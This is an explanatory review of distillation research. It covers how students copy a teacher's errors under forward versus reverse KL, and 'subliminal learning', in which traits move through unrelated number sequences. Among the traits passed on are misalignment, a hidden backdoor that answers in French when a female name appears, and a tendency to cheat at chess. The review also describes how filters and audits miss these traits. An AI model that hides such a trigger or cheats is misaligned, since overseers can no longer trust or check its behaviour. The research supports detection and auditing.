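Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, ran this comparison by training 4,189 models in 22 set-ups, covering 9 network designs and 7 datasets of images, sounds and text. In most runs, the student had the same design and initial parameters as its teacher, so it could in principle have matched the teacher exactly. It trained on a mixture of true labels and the teacher's soft labels, with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the soft labels.

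Mason-Williams and colleagues compared distilled students with two controls. The first was a model trained independently on the true labels. It started from the teacher's initial parameters but saw the examples in a different order, so it showed how often two such models agree when neither has learned from the other. The second was trained like the distilled student, except that its soft labels gave every answer the same probability. These uniform labels discourage overconfidence, as a real teacher's soft labels can, but contain no information from the teacher. They counted a student as having learned from its teacher only if it resembled the teacher significantly more than both controls did on most of their similarity measures.

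The uniform targets often produced the most accurate model. The table gives the best accuracy over the three weights:

| Task | Independent model | Uniform targets | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Small photographs, with distorted training images | 64.0% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet photographs, larger teacher | 68.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |

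For spoken commands and small photographs, the student's gain in accuracy is not evidence that it learned anything from its teacher, because training on targets made without a teacher produced higher accuracy. The other two tasks give better evidence that it did.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

To find out what the students had learned, Mason-Williams and colleagues split agreement in two:

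$$A_{\text{right}} = P(\text{student} = \text{teacher} \mid \text{teacher is right})$$

$$A_{\text{wrong}} = P(\text{student} = \text{teacher} \mid \text{teacher is wrong})$$

Mason-Williams and colleagues then subtracted the same quantities for the best control. In the Shakespeare task, distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by up to 10 percentage points and with its right answers by just over 2. With distorted training photographs, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 12 points, again far more than agreement on right ones. When a Shakespeare student had half its teacher's width, the largest increases were 6.3 points for wrong answers and 1.9 for right ones. They conclude that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately.

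Raising the temperature didn't stop students from copying errors. At temperature 4, the narrower student's largest increases in agreement with the teacher fell to almost nothing on right answers (0.1 points), but only to about a third of their earlier size on wrong answers (2.2 points). Wider students copied more right and wrong answers. Going from a tenth of the teacher's width to its full width multiplied the increase in agreement by about 2.4 on right answers and by more than 5 on wrong ones.

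Agreement on right answers starts high and has little room to rise, so these increases don't show that students copy errors more readily than right answers. In the published figures for the Shakespeare task, the teacher and the independent model each predicted about 57% of characters correctly and disagreed on 24.6% of all characters. Since they were equally accurate, the teacher must have been right where the independent model was wrong about as often as the reverse. Both cases are disagreements, so each makes up at most half of the 24.6%, or 12.3% of all characters. The independent model therefore agreed with at least 79% of the teacher's right answers and at most 71% of its wrong ones.

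The overall figures are consistent with a student that preferentially copies the teacher's errors and with one that doesn't. Suppose, within the limits above, that the independent model disagreed with 11% of the teacher's right answers and 43% of its wrong ones. If distillation then removed 24% of the disagreements in each group, agreement would rise by 2.6 points on right answers and 10.3 on wrong ones, which is close to the reported result and requires no preference for errors. But if the independent model disagreed with 21% of the right answers and 29% of the wrong ones, the reported increases would mean that distillation removed about a tenth of the disagreements on right answers and a third of those on wrong ones.

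The copied mistakes also did less damage than a 10-point increase might imply. The teacher was wrong on about 43% of characters, so the student copied additional mistakes on about 4.3% of all characters. If it would otherwise have got those characters right, its accuracy should have fallen by about 3 points, even after counting the right answers it gained elsewhere. Its accuracy rose by 0.7 points instead, so most of the copied mistakes must have replaced different mistakes. Many were also reasonable guesses, since nobody can reliably predict the next character of a play.

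Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the imbalance by the gradient of the distillation loss, which pushes the student towards a wrong answer in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. This explains how errors transfer, but the same push applies to right answers. A simpler reason for the imbalance is that the distilled student and both controls already learn the right answers from the true labels, while the teacher's mistakes come only from the teacher.

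### A better teacher that passed on more mistakes

The photograph experiments show that a teacher's error on new inputs can be a poor predictor of what its student will copy. Mason-Williams and colleagues first trained teachers on undistorted photographs. These teachers got 99.98% of the training images right but only about 61% of the test images, and their students' agreement with wrong answers rose by 0.2 points. Teachers trained on randomly distorted images were more accurate on the test images, at about 64%, but got only 84% of the training images right, and their students showed the 12-point rise.

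A student learns from its teacher's outputs only on the training inputs. A teacher that has memorised the labels of those inputs returns almost exactly the true labels, so the student is never trained on the mistakes the teacher makes on other images. The relevant error rate is therefore the teacher's error rate on the inputs it will label. Language-model teachers often answer questions that were not in their training data, so memorised answers don't mask their mistakes.

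### Mistakes added and mistakes removed

An experiment in particle physics shows how much a student can gain overall while copying its teacher's mistakes. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained five small students from each of six teachers to distinguish jets (narrow sprays of particles recorded at a collider) produced by top quarks from background jets. They set each model's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it wrongly accepted.

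In all 30 pairings, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained on true labels alone. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had, so jets that are hard for every model don't fully explain the shared mistakes.

These are the results for a standard transformer taught by the strongest teacher. The row totals are estimates based on the size of the test set and the teacher's reported error rate:

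| Background jets | Student trained alone accepts | Distilled student accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher correctly rejects (about 200,000) | 303 | 100 |
| Teacher wrongly accepts (about 310) | 211 | 235 |

Distillation cut the student's total mistakes by about a third, from 514 to 335. The student made 203 fewer mistakes where the teacher was right and 24 more where the teacher was wrong. By Mason-Williams and colleagues' measure, this would still count as severe error transfer, because agreement with the teacher's right answers rose by only 0.1 points, from 99.85% to 99.95%, while agreement with its wrong answers rose by about 8 points, from 68% to 76%. These percentages are calculated within each group, so they don't reflect that the teacher was right hundreds of times more often than it was wrong.

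Distillation removed more mistakes than it added in every teacher-student pairing. The margin was smallest with the weakest teacher, where distillation removed 102 of one student's mistakes and added 67. The experiment had no uniform-target control, so part of the improvement may have come from softer labels rather than the teacher's knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that students can outperform a weak teacher because of this effect and the true labels.

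Distillation improved the student overall but made it worse on inputs that the teacher handled badly. The researchers sorted the top-quark jets by the teacher's confidence in the right answer, and found that the teacher mistook about half of the lowest tenth for background. A student trained without the teacher did better than the teacher on those jets, while distillation made the student more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

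### Planting a mistake

With natural mistakes, it is hard to know what a particular student would have done without its teacher. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a teacher to make a mistake that the student almost never makes. Mason-Williams and colleagues did this by replacing every "the" with "tha" in a teacher's training text. They then counted how often each model completed "th" in either way on clean text:

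| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Independent model | 106 | 665 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The independent model's 106 cases probably come from words such as "that". With a weight of 0.1 on the teacher, the student never made the mistake in its completions, and with a weight of 0.9 it made the mistake almost as often as the teacher. Students trained on uniform targets stayed close to the independent model, so the altered teacher must have caused the mistake.

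Li and colleagues planted errors in teacher models to test whether on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, also passes on mistakes that the student rarely makes. The main task was to score eight items, such as products found by a shopping search, and return the scores as a list. They trained teachers to close the list after the seventh item, so the output still looks like a proper list but is missing one item. The teachers did this in 19% to 22% of sampled outputs, while the students did it at most once in 808 samples before distillation.

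They then trained each student with forward KL and with reverse KL, using the same teacher, prompts and starting parameters. Training lasted 42 steps of 128 prompts each. The table gives the increase in the student's error rate, in percentage points:

| Student and teacher (billions of parameters) | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
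| Llama, 3 and 8 | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 and 9 | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 and 9 | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 and 9 | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 and 32 | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

Forward KL raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points across the four model families, and reverse KL by less than 0.05. Students fine-tuned on text the teacher had written (ordinary off-policy distillation) had error rates of 19% to 23%, about the same as the teachers'.

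The contrast between forward and reverse KL held regardless of how often the teacher made the mistake. When teachers closed the list early in 2% to 78% of outputs, students trained with reverse KL did so at a rate at or near zero. The contrast also held for a mistake in content. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to write database queries that sometimes requested two results instead of one, so the query was valid but the answer was wrong. The teacher did this in 12.9% of the relevant samples. After 84 steps, the forward-KL students did it in 12.8%, while the reverse-KL students never did it in 1,700 samples.

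Students sometimes learned to go wrong at the same point as the teacher but made a different mistake, which a search for the teacher's exact wording would miss. One teacher sometimes wrote a particular made-up product code for the seventh item. Its forward-KL students never wrote that code, but they wrote some other nonexistent code in 12.3% of samples. Another teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after a database query. Its forward-KL students also failed to stop after the query, but they usually wrote a second query instead.

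### What the size of the gradient does

Li and colleagues' formulas for the two update speeds predict this contrast, because the reverse-KL update gets smaller as the student becomes less likely to make the mistake. Other differences between the two methods could also have caused it, so the researchers tested several of them.

- **Smaller steps overall.** At ten times the original learning rate, reverse KL changed the parameters slightly more than forward KL did. It still raised the error rate by only 0.1 points in the main set of runs, against 22.9 for forward KL.
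- **Too few steps.** Fine-tuning the same starting student on the teacher's text, with the same number of steps and the original learning rate, raised the error rate by 10.1 points.
- **Failure to sample the mistake.** A version of reverse KL that scored every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the student had written it, produced the mistake in 2 of 4,000 samples.

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention on the gradient. At each position, the gradient on the logits has a direction, which determines which tokens become more or less likely relative to each other, and a size, which determines how strongly. The decision to close the list after the seventh item made up 0.6% of positions and contributed about 0.1% of the total gradient under reverse KL, compared with 5% to 14% under forward KL.

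Li and colleagues kept the direction of the reverse-KL gradient but gave it the forward-KL size at that one decision, leaving every other position alone. They also did the opposite, giving forward KL the reverse-KL size there. The table shows the share of sampled lists that the students closed early after 42 steps. All four methods scored the full vocabulary:

| Training method | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
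| Reverse KL | 0.05% | 0% |
| Reverse KL with forward-KL size at the decision | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Forward KL | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Forward KL with reverse-KL size at the decision | 8.8% | 0% |

A larger gradient at the decision was enough to pass on the mistake in both model families. It was also necessary for Llama, where shrinking it stopped forward KL from passing on the mistake. For Qwen3, shrinking it only halved the effect. Updates from other positions in the text also affected this decision, since all positions share the same parameters.

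Reverse KL protected the student from the error by only a small margin. Tripling the reverse-KL gradient at the decision raised the error rate by 7.2 points within the 42 steps. Mixing in forward KL at a weight of 5% raised it by 9.6 points, so training that combines forward and reverse KL may lose most of the protection.

Reverse KL protected students from the mistake with little or no loss of task quality. For every forward-KL student that made the mistake in at least 5% of samples, Li and colleagues found a comparable reverse-KL student that made it much less often and whose quality was higher or at most one point lower. They tested only mistakes, so they don't know whether reverse KL also delays rare useful behaviour.

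### When reverse KL does pass on the mistake

Reverse KL delays the copying of a rare mistake but doesn't always prevent it. When Li and colleagues extended training from 42 to 210 steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 students came to make the mistake about as often as the teacher. The other five never made it more than once in 800 samples. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so the absence of the mistake in one run doesn't show that the next will avoid it. On the same task, 2 of 8 Olmo 3 students and 1 of 24 Llama students picked up the mistake and kept making it. The researchers can't explain the difference between model families.

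A student that already makes the mistake occasionally is much less protected against learning it from the teacher. In Qwen3 students that started with an error rate of 0.11%, the rate rose by 11.7 percentage points on average within 42 steps, whereas in those that started at 0.05% it rose by only 1.0. A larger Qwen3.5 student lost the protection at a starting error rate between 0.09% and 0.33%. A few faulty examples in the fine-tuning before on-policy training may be enough to remove the protection, since the Qwen3 students that started at 0.11% had trained on only 25 faulty lists, and those that started at 0.05% on 10.

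A student can also pick up a teacher's rare mistake while learning a related, more frequent decision. Li and colleagues prepared a student that often ran past the end of a list but never closed it early. Its teacher closed the list correctly, except that it sometimes stopped one item too soon. Training with reverse KL corrected the student's overruns but raised its rate of closing early by 9.0 points. Training with a teacher that never closed early corrected the overruns just as well and raised that rate by less than 0.1 points. Most likely, the push to close the list sooner affected both the overruns and the early closing.

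Extrapolation, which pushes the student beyond the teacher's probabilities, makes these cases worse. The table compares ordinary reverse KL with an extrapolation setting of $\lambda = 1.4$, again giving the increase in the error rate in points:

| Qwen3 student before training | Ordinary reverse KL | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Closes early in 1.3% of samples | 19.8 | 48.1 |
| Closes early in 3.8% of samples | 16.5 | 35.1 |
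| Never closes early, but often overruns | 9.0 | 94.6 |

When the student started without the mistake or a related habit, extrapolation usually made no difference within 42 steps. The exception was one run with the smallest Qwen3.5 student, whose error rate rose by about 70 points.

The delay may not apply to a teacher's natural habits either. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the training budget, reverse-KL students adopted phrases that hadn't appeared in 1,024 samples taken from the student before training. For the median such phrase, training closed 97% of the gap between how often the student originally used it and how often the teacher did. Most of these phrases were made of words the student already used, so they may have been easier to learn than the planted mistakes.

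### Why the most likely output hides the mistake

Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so hides any mistake that is less likely than the correct choice. A student that ends a list early with a probability of 0.2 passes such a test, but users who receive sampled outputs get an incomplete list one time in five.

The Qwen3 students trained with forward KL produced valid greedy outputs 99.7% of the time, although their sampled error rate had risen by 13.4 points. The mistake became obvious in greedy outputs only when extrapolation made it more likely than the correct choice on many prompts, and validity then fell as low as 43.5%. For Llama and Olmo 3, greedy tests showed some damage after forward-KL training, with validity a few points below the 95.3% maximum possible on that dataset, but they still understated the problem.

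Mason-Williams and colleagues' measure of agreement on right and wrong answers has the same weakness, because it compares only each model's most likely answer. A teacher could make a wrong answer much more probable in its student without changing the result. Mason-Williams and colleagues also compare the models' full probability distributions, which could detect the shift.

Scoring only the usable outputs can also hide mistakes. Li and colleagues looked at 13 groups of saved models that each contained both a healthy and a failing model. When they chose the model with the best ranking quality on outputs that a program could read, they picked a failing model 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice. When they scored unusable outputs as zero, they never picked a failing model. This is because a model that fails on hard inputs can look better if its failures don't count. Thirteen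 groups are too few for precise percentages.

### Auditing a student on sampled outputs

Li and colleagues recommend measuring how often the student makes each of the teacher's mistakes before distillation, reporting sampled error rates alongside greedy results, and scoring invalid outputs as zero. Their other results suggest how to turn this into a full audit:

1. Write a check for each known teacher mistake. The check should catch any wrong turn at that point, because the student may not repeat the teacher's wording.
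2. Sample the starting student at temperature 1 and record how often it makes each mistake, including related ones such as overrunning the list.
3. After training, sample the student on prompts it hasn't seen, using the temperature that users will get. Compare its error rate with the starting rate and, if possible, with that of a student trained by a teacher without the mistake.
4. Count every unusable output as a failure.
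5. Repeat the test on the final version from every training run, because runs with different random seeds can end up with very different error rates.

Measuring how often the student makes a mistake before training takes the largest sample, because training can amplify even very rare mistakes. Reverse KL amplified one from a starting rate of 0.11%. Li and colleagues usually drew four samples for each of about 200 prompts, but 800 independent samples have a 41% chance of containing no example of a mistake that rare. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 2,700 samples. To measure the starting rates of 0.05% and 0.11%, they drew 300,600 samples from each of the two starting students. Samples from the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so a fixed number of samples is more informative when it covers more prompts.

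## Experiments on traits passed on through unrelated data

The mistakes that Li and colleagues planted were visible in the teachers' outputs, where some lists were one score short. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait. For example, a student can pick up a liking for owls from lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and more than a dozen later studies have tried to explain, extend or stop it.

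### The original experiment

Cloud and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. Give a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation.
2. Have this teacher write number sequences, computer code or reasoning traces for mathematics problems.
3. Discard every output that breaks the required format or refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, without the system prompt.
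5. Ask this student about the trait, for example what its favourite animal is.

The teacher is typically shown a few numbers and asked to reply with up to ten more and nothing else. The student therefore trains on lines such as "654, 823, 571".

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the journal version, gives the main result for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Both groups trained on numbers, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference.

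Misalignment transferred in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. Its students became misaligned even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. In another test, they trained students only on reasoning traces that reached the right answer and looked harmless. Even with this filtering, students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

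In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave misaligned answers in a similar experiment with open models. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to be malicious, a Qwen student gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time and a Llama student 0.6%. Neither model gave any before training.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed signs of the trait. They asked language models to find it in the data, put the data in a model's prompt as examples, and read many of the outputs themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

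The failure of transfer between different models is further evidence against a hidden meaning in the data. If the data contained a message that any capable reader could understand, any capable student should be able to learn from it. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both were trained from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training). The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

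### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student has the same initial weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

For squared error, the reason takes only a few lines. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \delta$, with $\delta$ small. On an input $x$, the two models' outputs differ by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J(x)$ holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\,\delta$. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

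$$\delta^\top\left(\eta\, J^\top J\,\delta\right) = \eta\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's extra training had no first-order effect on its output for $x$.

A toy model shows what this does to a trait. Suppose a single weight $w$ sets how much a model likes owls and also slightly affects the numbers it writes. Its output on each of $m$ number prompts is $w$ plus $k$ other weights that matter only for that prompt. All weights start at zero, and the teacher differs only in having $w = 1$. A student that learns the teacher's numbers by gradient descent spreads the change over all the weights involved, and ends with

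$$w = \frac{m}{m+k}$$

The student acquires 10% of the teacher's preference for owls with one prompt and nine other weights, and 90% with 81 prompts. It reproduces the numbers perfectly in both cases. In a different model, the weights that fit the numbers may be unrelated to owls.

The theorem covers only one small training step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds, and it doesn't predict the size of the effect. It also concerns a teacher whose weights differ from the student's, but in the main experiment the teacher that preferred owls had the same weights as the student and a different prompt.

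The theorem applies to neural networks in general, and Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small digit classifier. Their student learned to classify digits without seeing any handwritten digits or any of the teacher's scores for the digit classes. The student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment, which recognised 3s without having seen one, had still trained on images of other digits.

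*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) adds evidence that arbitrary details of the weights affect transfer. When they added random noise to the weights of teacher and student, transfer rose 1.9-fold in Gemma and 1.3-fold in Llama.

### Rare tokens where teachers differ

One explanation is that the signal lies in a small part of the data. A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would continue most number sequences in the same way, but would write different digits at a few positions. Schrodi and colleagues call these digits divergence tokens, and tested the idea by leaving them out of the student's training loss. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated the effect.

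Zur and colleagues had earlier proposed that some words and numbers are entangled, so that raising a model's probability for "owl" also raises its probability for, say, 087. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits still transferred when Schrodi and colleagues trained only on tokens without such links.

The order of the numbers matters more in some models than in others. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made artificial sequences by drawing each number independently, based on how often the teacher chose it as its first number. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to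 36% in OLMo models with 1 billion. Much of the signal in Pythia therefore comes from how often the teacher writes each number.

### An internal direction

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how training on digits gives the student model a liking for cats. Blank and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the student. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model towards a behaviour such as talking about cats.

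Blank and colleagues calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference in activations between a prompt about loving cats and a neutral prompt. The student's vector was the average change in activations that fine-tuning produced. The two became more and more alike during training, whereas ordinary number sequences produced a similarity of only about 0.1. To find out whether the vectors caused the transfer, they made four changes:

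- With the teacher's vector removed while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait.
- With the vector added and the cat prompt removed, the teacher's numbers still passed on the trait.
- Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it express the trait.
- Undoing the change along that vector in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

This also helps explain why students pick up some traits and not others. Across 16 animals, the more strongly an animal's vector steered the untrained model, the more strongly students tended to acquire the preference for that animal (rank correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer the model, and none of those preferences transferred. Tang and colleagues found a similar association in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after accounting for the strength of the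 teacher's own preference.

Under the steering account, a prompted teacher is closer to the kind of teacher the theorem covers. Adding a constant vector to a layer's output is the same as changing that layer's bias weights, so a prompt that acts like such a vector makes the teacher behave as if its weights had changed slightly.

Each example contributes very little to passing on a trait. Liu and colleagues scored number sequences by how much more likely the trait prompt made them. A single sequence's score correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). They then trained separate students on groups of sequences with different average scores. Over 200 steps, a group's average score correlated strongly with how far its student moved towards the trait (0.77 to 0.85).

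### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts only 64,000.

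Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA). In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at lower and higher ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. At the best rank, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 13% with an empty one. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

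Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reject the pattern across ranks reported by Nief and colleagues, who used the same learning rate at every rank although low ranks need higher rates in this set-up. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

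More data offsets the weaker transfer at higher ranks. An earlier post by Feng, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), reports clear transfer under full fine-tuning as the data grew towards a million examples. The examples have to be different from one another. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

The toy model behaves in the same way. A lower rank reduces $k$ because it leaves the student fewer other weights for fitting the numbers. New examples increase $m$, while repeated examples change neither $k$ nor $m$. Feng and colleagues similarly propose that limits on training favour simple solutions, and that the simple solution here is to adopt the teacher's preference. In support, they found that penalising large weight changes let a rank-256 student acquire the trait about as strongly as a rank-8 student without the penalty.

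Tang and colleagues independently found that traits transferred in Pythia under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. Transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor the adaptive optimisers that Blank and colleagues had thought essential. LoRA still matters in practice because it makes transfer possible with about ten thousand examples and because many commercial fine-tuning services use it.

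The three explanations are largely compatible. Divergence tokens describe the signal in the data, the steering vector describes what changes in the student, and the results on rank and data describe when training produces that change. Later results contradict only the strong form of the artefact claim.

### Abilities and backdoors

A liking for cats is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits that are harder to induce, using Qwen models as both teacher and student:

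| Trait | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, accuracy | Untrained model: 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting a random function, share of variance explained | Best linear formula: 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Answering in French when the prompt has a female name | Same student, male names: 0.0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Untrained model: 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly every game |

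For letter counting, the researchers trained the student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to everyday instructions, after removing anything about counting letters or spelling. In their first version of this experiment, the training raised the student's accuracy to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, and the best system prompt they tried reached 29.8%.

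Letter counting also tests the steering account. Dubiński and colleagues fitted a vector directly to labelled counting problems, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, below the best student's 59.8%. For counts of 11 to 15, which were outside the teacher's training range, the student got 11.1% right and the vector got none right. The student had therefore learned more than this vector could reproduce. However, the vector acted on only one token at one layer, and an intervention on more tokens or layers might do better.

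The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. The student, trained on number sequences with no names and no French, also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on. An audit using only male names would have missed the backdoor.

These figures come from conditions that favour transfer. For the last three traits in the table, students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When they trained on sampled text instead, the random function did not transfer, though the student learned to answer with four whole numbers. The backdoor transferred through sampled text, but this required 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. In all but the chess experiment, the best results also required restricting LoRA to the model's attention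 layers, which is not standard practice.

The trait a student acquires may not be exactly the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on data from a teacher with one preference changed the student's probabilities for 30 related answers. Data from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of evaluations, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one, but the preferred answer still gained the most about a quarter of the time, compared with 1 in 30 by chance.

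### From numbers to images

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only number sequences to train a Qwen model that handles both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's trait. When an image generator used one of these students to read its prompts, it drew the student's animal more often, typically by 4 to 9 percentage points. Colours and art styles hardly changed.

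The topic transferred more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% when their teacher hated it.

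### From a judge's scores

In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the student writes eight lists of invented syllables or numbers for each prompt and receives none of the teacher's text. Each list's score is the log probability that a judge model with a favourite animal assigns to it. Training makes the lists with above-average scores more likely.

Kim and Choi trained pairs of students from the same starting point, with judges that preferred different animals. They found reliable transfer in 17 of 46 usable set-ups. When they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared.

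The effect was small. One shift, given as an example of its size, changes the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%. In several set-ups with reliable transfer, the student's sampled choices didn't measurably change. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced students' answers. Each preference judgement gives a student very little information, but many rounds of them can still pass on a trait.

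### How the effect grows during pretraining

Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with saved copies of Pythia from different stages of pretraining. Transfer was weak in the early copies and then rose sharply, at a point that varied between models. Teachers made from the early copies could learn a near-perfect preference for an animal, so a weak preference in the teacher doesn't explain the weak transfer.

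Pairing teachers and students from different training stages showed that passing on a trait and picking one up are separate abilities. For example, the copy saved after 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student. Multiplying one factor for the teacher by another for the student, with a correction for how close the two stages were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. A model that fails to acquire a trait from its own copy may therefore still acquire one from a different teacher.

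### Do traits pass between model families?

Most tests on larger models find little or no transfer between model families. Dubiński and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron on a letter-counting Qwen teacher's answers to everyday instructions. Nemotron then scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the task. Liu and colleagues used number sequences to test all pairings of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and trained each student on the sequences expected to affect it most. Students named the owl 7% to 29% of the time when the teacher was the same model, compared with at most about 2% for a different model.

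Blank and colleagues tested OLMo and Qwen without training any students. If the two models shared a signal, steering OLMo towards a trait should help it predict the numbers generated by a Qwen teacher with that trait. Steering instead made OLMo's predictions worse. This is consistent with the absence of transfer between the two models, but it is indirect evidence.

Some preferences pass between model families when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary prompts, although letter counting did not. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between families through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work that found subtle traces of the preference in such data, which people and language models could often identify by reading it. They think these traces explain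 the transfer between families, because any model can pick up the text's faint meaning, whereas transfer through number sequences depends on quirks of one model's weights.

Tang and colleagues' results don't fit that division neatly, because they found transfer through numbers between different small models. They counted the runs in which a student's probability for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

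| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, chance would rarely have produced a third as many such runs. Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability.

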